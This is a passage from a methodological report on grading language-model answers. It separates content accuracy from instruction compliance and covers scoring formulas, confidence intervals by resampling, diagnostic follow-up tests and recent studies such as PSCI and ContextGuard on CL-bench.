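The axes do not correspond exactly to content and compliance. Accuracy and completeness are content, but instruction following includes addressing a particular part of the question, which can depend on what the answer states. Communication quality covers clear writing that nobody explicitly asked for. *Position* (2026), a paper on medical AI, found that 150 of the 1,135 criteria in HealthBench Professional (13%) concerned non-medical matters such as formatting or asking for context, but asking a patient for context is not a matter of form. The axes therefore cannot replace content and instruction tags.

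*FinFIRST* (2026), a benchmark of financial research questions, publishes an unweighted score, a weighted score, a strict pass rate and a score for each of three groups of criteria. It also gives the points assigned to each group, with 60% of the total for finding raw information, 17% for checking sources, and 24% for calculating and forming the answer.

Its two overall scores also use different averages. The weighted score gives each question 100 points, while the unweighted one pools all 701 criteria, so questions with long rubrics count more. For example, if a model meets all 3 criteria for one question and 15 of 30 for another, the two questions average 0.75, but the pooled score is 18/33, or 0.55.

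Separate averages do not show how often one answer succeeds in both respects. In FACTS Multimodal, a companion to FACTS Grounding with questions about images, Cheng and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Pro covered the essential facts in 67.7% of its answers and avoided contradictions in 58.8%. From these figures alone, the share that did both could be anywhere from 26.5% to 58.8%, and the published figure is 46.9%. Likewise, a report with separate content and compliance scores should also include the number of answers that fully met both sets of criteria.

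### Choosing a rule by purpose

**To check whether a system is ready to deploy**, the tester should first decide which faults make an answer unusable. For the lease task, these include a wrong notice period, an invented term and, if software needs all three bullets, a missing bullet. Any one of these should fail the answer, and the main result should be the share of answers that pass. Less serious faults can go into a separate quality score. Answer B fails this check, and Answer A passes only if a person, rather than software, will read it.

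For research that compares models, two scores are usually the best main result. If a leaderboard also needs a total, its designers should fix the content weight in advance and show whether other reasonable weights change the ranking. If two models swap places under those weights, the total does not establish which is better.

A training reward must be a single number, but a hard gate on every requirement can leave the model with nothing to learn from. Yu and colleagues used a common method that samples several answers to each question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If the gate gives every answer zero, the comparison cannot show which was better. A weighted sum with a few narrow gates or softer links mostly avoids this problem. The developer should still record content and compliance separately during training, because better formatting alone could raise the total.

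### What a report should state

A published result should include:

- the content score and the compliance score, with confidence intervals and the number of criteria behind each;
- the share of answers that met every content criterion, every instruction criterion, and both;
- the formula for any total, including its weights, gates, caps and pass cutoff;
- scores before and after each gate, and how many answers it rejected;
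- whether the averages give equal weight to tasks or to criteria, and how they treat a task with no instruction criteria;
- the number of missing, truncated and unreadable answers, and how each kind counted;
- the results on mixed criteria;
- the score that a blank answer would get;
- the judge's model, version and prompt, what it could see, and its accuracy on each kind of criterion.

If the licence and privacy rules allow it, the authors should also publish the tagged criteria and the verdict on each. Readers who disagree with the chosen weights or gates can then apply their own without rerunning the models.

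## Using separate scores to find what a model gets wrong

A low content score could mean that the model missed a passage, misread it, or had no room for the facts under a word limit. Comparing the content score with the compliance score narrows the possible causes. Repeating the task with one thing changed can often distinguish between the remaining causes.

### Reading the four combinations

The two scores can move fairly independently. In *Separating Constraint Compliance from Semantic Accuracy* (2025), which tested models on prompts compressed to different lengths, they had a correlation of only 0.19. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) graded reports on five criteria, and the least correlated pair was factual integrity and format, at 0.45. A tester should therefore expect to see all four combinations:

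| Content | Compliance | Possible causes | First follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | The model can do the task, or the task is too easy | Read the few failures, then try harder documents |
| High | Low | The model missed an instruction or couldn't carry it out, or the format check is too strict | Move the instruction into the request |
| Low | High | The model missed or misread a passage, or the format left too little room for the facts | Remove the format instructions, then shorten the document |
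| Low | Low | The model misunderstood the request, lost track of a long input or hit the output limit | Read the raw answers, then try all three changes |

The tester should sort individual answers, because averages can hide the pattern. If half of a model's answers resemble Answer A and half resemble Answer B, the model averages 0.75 on content and 0.63 on compliance. It then looks mediocre at both, although every answer is perfect on one of the two.

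"High" also needs a reference point. A blank page scores 0.75 for compliance on the lease rubric, so an evasive answer can look obedient.

Before running any follow-up, the tester should rule out the parsing problems described earlier. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026), when a large Qwen model was asked for a direct answer, it usually left out the box that the prompt required, so strict scoring couldn't parse its replies.

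### Removing the format instructions

For the first follow-up, the tester asks the two lease questions without the four instructions and grades only the content. If a model that produced Answer B now gives 180 days and subtracts the deposit, the instructions probably contributed to its earlier errors. It is best to remove only the word limit first, to see how much of the gain comes from the extra length.

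In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) ran this comparison on mathematics, science and logic questions. Asking for JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX lowered the average accuracy of all six open-weight models. Most of the loss came from the request itself rather than from software that forces valid output. Three newer closed models lost almost no accuracy without that software.

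Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, added a useful control. A prompt that asks for JSON is usually longer than one that doesn't, so Fan also wrote a prose prompt that asked for the same steps without the structure. The table shows accuracy on hard mathematics problems:

| Model | Short prompt | Detailed prose prompt | Detailed JSON prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
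| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

Most of the loss for the two weaker models came from the structure. Haiku's loss was largely due to JSON answers being cut off at the output limit. GPT-4o-mini's loss remained when its output limit was four times as high.

Lee and colleagues found no loss for the same Haiku model. The results probably differ because Fan used harder problems and a much more demanding format, with separate fields for the approach, the steps and their verification. The size of the effect therefore depends on the model, the task and the format, and a format of three short bullets may cause no loss.

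A second version of the test lets the model answer freely and then asks it to reformat its answer. In Fan's study, this recovered 80% of Haiku's loss and 87% of GPT-4o-mini's. A model that scores well on both content and compliance this way can do each task separately but struggles to do them together.

### Shortening the document

If the content score stays low without the format instructions, the tester can cut the lease down to the relevant clauses. The short version must keep both the original clause 22.1 and the amendment that replaces it. Otherwise, the test removes the conflict that the model got wrong.

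If the model still answers 90 days, it probably fails to recognize that the amendment takes priority. If it now answers 180, the problem was either finding the clauses or the length of the lease. To tell these apart, the tester can keep the relevant clauses together at the start and add irrelevant text until the lease is as long as before. If the model still answers correctly, it had trouble finding the clauses, and if it fails again, it has trouble with length itself.

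Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) used this kind of padding in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. With inputs of 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B recited the relevant text exactly for 970 of 1,000 problems, but its accuracy was 24.2% lower than with short inputs. Padding with blank space also lowered accuracy. The models tested are now old, and even among them, GPT-4o never lost more than 8.5 percentage points to blank space.

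In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) found that newer models recalled simple, invented facts almost perfectly from inputs of up to roughly 64,000–128,000 tokens. A 60-page lease is probably about 40,000 tokens, so a current model that gets the notice period wrong has more likely mishandled the amendment than failed to retrieve a clause. Near their limits, the models Eliav tested mostly refused to answer and never made up a missing fact, so the tester should count refusals separately from wrong answers.

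### Moving a buried instruction

The earlier test, copying a buried rule into the request, is most useful when the content score is high and the compliance score is low. It needs a control because copying the rule also repeats it and changes its position, and either change could help a model that had already found the rule.

*The Compliance Gap* (2026) found that models followed the same instructions 26% of the time when they appeared in a tool's description and 65% of the time when the prompt repeated them. But what the instruction asked for explained four times as much of the variation as where it appeared.

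The effect of position also differs between models. Eliav gave five models 160 rules at once, either in the system instruction or in the user's message. Two models did better with the rules in the system instruction, two did better with them in the user's message, and one did equally well with both. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) found that Claude and Gemini models complied more with instructions near the end of a prompt, while *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) found that an instruction's position in a list had no consistent effect.

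A good control is to move the rule to another part of the document without repeating it. If that helps as much as copying it into the request, position is a more likely explanation than repetition. The tester should also regrade the other criteria, because moving the rule can make other parts of the answer worse. In *MGAL* (2026), a long-document test with blanks to fill in, moving the instructions improved accuracy on nearby blanks and reduced it on distant ones.

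### Comparing two models

Suppose two models each answer 100 tasks, with ten content criteria per task. One model meets 80% of the criteria and the other meets 76%. As in the lease example, one mistake can make an answer fail several criteria, so the 1,000 verdicts for each model aren't independent.

If all 1,000 verdicts were independent, the standard error of the 80% score would be 1.3 percentage points. If the ten criteria in each task always passed or failed together, there would really be only 100 observations, and it would be 4.0 points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a formula that covers everything between these extremes:

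SE(clustered)² = SE² + (1/*n*²) ∑ (*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)(*s*ⱼ − *s̄*).

SE is the ordinary standard error, *n* is the number of verdicts, *s̄* is the average score, and the sum runs over every ordered pair of different verdicts from the same task. If verdicts from the same task tend to fall on the same side of the average, the sum is positive and the standard error grows. The standard error tripled in one of the paper's real examples.

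Resampling gives the same protection without a formula:

1. Draw 100 tasks at random from the 100, allowing repeats, and keep all the criteria and repeated runs that belong to each.
2. Calculate both models' scores on those tasks, and the difference between them.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the differences is the confidence interval.

Each resample must use the same draw of tasks for both models, as in *Measurement Risk in Supervised Financial NLP* (2026), so that a draw with many easy tasks helps both equally. Software such as *evalci* (2026) can resample whole groups. Accounting for these groups often widens confidence intervals substantially. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) ran 15 tasks five times each, and intervals that treated every attempt as independent were typically about 1.5 times too narrow.

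Tasks can also cluster by context. CL-bench has 1,899 tasks but only 500 contexts, so a tester should draw whole contexts with all their tasks. In *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark of research ideas, drawing whole contexts widened the intervals by 11–27% but did not change the ranking.

The same draws can show whether two models have different weaknesses. For each draw, the tester subtracts the compliance gap from the content gap. If the interval for the result includes zero, the data don't establish that one model's advantage is specific to content.

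### Listing the requirements first

If a model often overlooks rules in a document, making it list them before answering should help. In July 2026 Zhong and colleagues tested this on CL-bench with PSCI (private specification-contract induction). PSCI starts with the lists of obligations described earlier, which GPT-5.1 writes without seeing the rubric. The model then writes a draft with its list in view, checks the draft against each item, and fixes any failures.

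The method raised the share of tasks solved from 22.55% to 28.14%. It also used nearly five times as many tokens, but extra computation alone doesn't explain the gain. A majority vote over several answers used slightly more tokens and reached 24.12%. Other controls changed one part of the method at a time:

| Version | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Direct answer | 22.55% |
| Check and repair, with no list | 24.32% |
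| List, with no check or repair | 26.09% |
| List written after the draft, then check and repair | 23.67% |
| Same general list for every task, then check and repair | 24.00% |
| List from another task, with no check or repair | 19.80% |
| List from another task, then check and repair | 22.00% |
| Full method | 28.14% |

The shuffled lists, taken from other tasks, show that the gain depends on the list's content. They are a harsh control, though, because irrelevant demands can mislead the model. The general list is a fairer comparison, and the full method still beats it by about four points.

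Three annotators also compared 100 pairs of answers in which the automatic judge had failed the direct answer and passed the PSCI one. They confirmed 92 of those changes without knowing which answer was which. They didn't examine tasks where PSCI had turned a pass into a fail, so they didn't check the size of the net gain.

### Did the twelve other methods fail?

Zhong and colleagues compared PSCI with twelve existing methods of retrieval, reflection and checking, which solved between 19.00% and 23.33% of tasks. They concluded that better access to the document's content isn't enough.

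The paper's appendix states that every method ran three times on all 1,899 tasks, but the scores don't appear to match that. An average over that many answers could end in almost any two decimals, yet all twelve scores end in .00, .33 or .67, as multiples of 1/300 do when written as percentages. The category scores also fit a sample of 300 tasks. Of the 48 category scores, 46 are what samples of 108, 89, 70 and 33 tasks would produce, and those add up to 300. The direct answer's category scores don't all fit those sample sizes.

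The twelve methods therefore probably ran on a sample of 300 tasks. The standard error would then be about 2.4 points, so a method that truly added three or four points could have looked no better than a direct answer. This weakens the claim that the other methods don't help, but it doesn't affect the comparison between PSCI and the direct answer, where the gap is about four standard errors.

### What the PSCI result says about the distinction

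With PSCI, the share of specification criteria met rose from 76.7% to 82.1%, and the share of content criteria met rose from 73.4% to 77.5%. If PSCI worked only by reminding the model of rules about form, the content score should have stayed about the same, so the method doesn't improve compliance alone.

The share of specifications met rose from about 71% to 77% in the four subtypes that most clearly concern form. This gain is slightly larger than the one for content, but the pattern is the same.

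One of the paper's examples shows why the two are hard to separate. The task was to analyse how well a rowing crew kept time. The document gave a formula for a synchronisation score and an instruction to calculate a loss of efficiency only if the score was below 90. The direct answer gave a score of 87% and a loss of 0.9%, while the PSCI answer correctly gave 92% and no loss. Zhong and colleagues present the direct answer's error as a failure to follow a local specification. Under the fixed-facts test, it is a content error because the answer states the wrong figures.

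They also report that the model's own list covered 83% of the criteria that PSCI still failed, and conclude that the main remaining problem is carrying out known requirements. This is clearly a problem, but the 83% overstates it because "covered" includes partial coverage. For example, a list might include logging every gap but not the exact flag to use, and a model that then omits the flag hasn't ignored its list. Their coverage and pass rates imply that the list fully covered about 37% of the failed requirements and partly covered 46%.

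### ContextGuard

*ContextGuard* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a similar approach with a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-4B. The model drafts an answer after a reminder to reread its instructions. It then sorts its work into confirmed constraints, confirmed facts, possible omissions and possible errors, and revises only the last two. The share of CL-bench tasks solved rose from 9.64% to 13.85%. These figures aren't comparable with PSCI's because the model and the judge were both different.

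The study reports failure rates by type of requirement:

| Type of requirement | Failed before | Failed after |
|---|---|---|
| Format and wording | 26.01% | 23.64% |
| Procedure and coordination | 24.65% | 24.39% |
| Calculation and verification | 31.92% | 29.71% |
| Conditional rules | 20.40% | 17.59% |
| Style and audience | 24.78% | 21.75% |

Format and calculation improved by almost the same amount, so this method doesn't isolate compliance either. The table is still more useful than the total because it shows that calculation was this model's weakest area before and after, and that the method barely helped with procedures. A developer could use that to decide what to work on next.

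Removing the reminder lowered the share of tasks solved to 12.22%, which fits the earlier finding that a general reminder helped on ReFormBench.

ContextGuard's revisions solved 140 tasks that the original answers had failed, but broke 60 of the 183 that the original answers had solved. Ordinary self-revision, without the protected lists, broke 58 and newly solved only 74. ContextGuard did better because it repaired more answers, not because it broke fewer. But without protection for the confirmed material, it broke 88. Anyone testing a revision method should count both kinds of change for each type of criterion, because a net gain can hide a loss on one type.

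### Built-in thinking

Some models can write out their reasoning before they answer, and users can turn this on or off. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (Senthil Kumar, June 2026) compared the two modes on IFEval's short prompts, using five sizes of Qwen3. Thinking lowered the share of prompts passed by only 0.6 to 3.5 percentage points, but 10% to 20% of prompts changed from pass to fail or the reverse.

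Thinking raised the pass rate by 5.3 points on constraints that require planning across the whole answer, such as a word count or a number of placeholders. It lowered the rate by 8.5 points on constraints that a single mistake can break, such as using no commas, writing only in capitals or ending with an exact phrase. Its effect on constraints for the number of bullets and valid JSON had no consistent direction.

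Thinking sometimes made answers longer, and longer answers offer more chances for mistakes. Among pairs of similar length, the loss on exact constraints shrank to about two points. Senthil Kumar defined the groups after seeing the Qwen3 results, so the pattern in those models partly results from how the groups were defined. Better evidence comes from four Hunyuan models that weren't used to define the groups. All four improved on the planning group and got worse on the exact group.

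For the lease task, this suggests that thinking might help a model stay under 100 words without helping it produce exactly three bullets. A single compliance score could stay the same while both results changed, so keeping the verdict on each instruction is useful. IFEval has no long documents and doesn't grade facts, so the study can't show whether thinking would also change the content score. A tester could find out by running the lease task with and without thinking.
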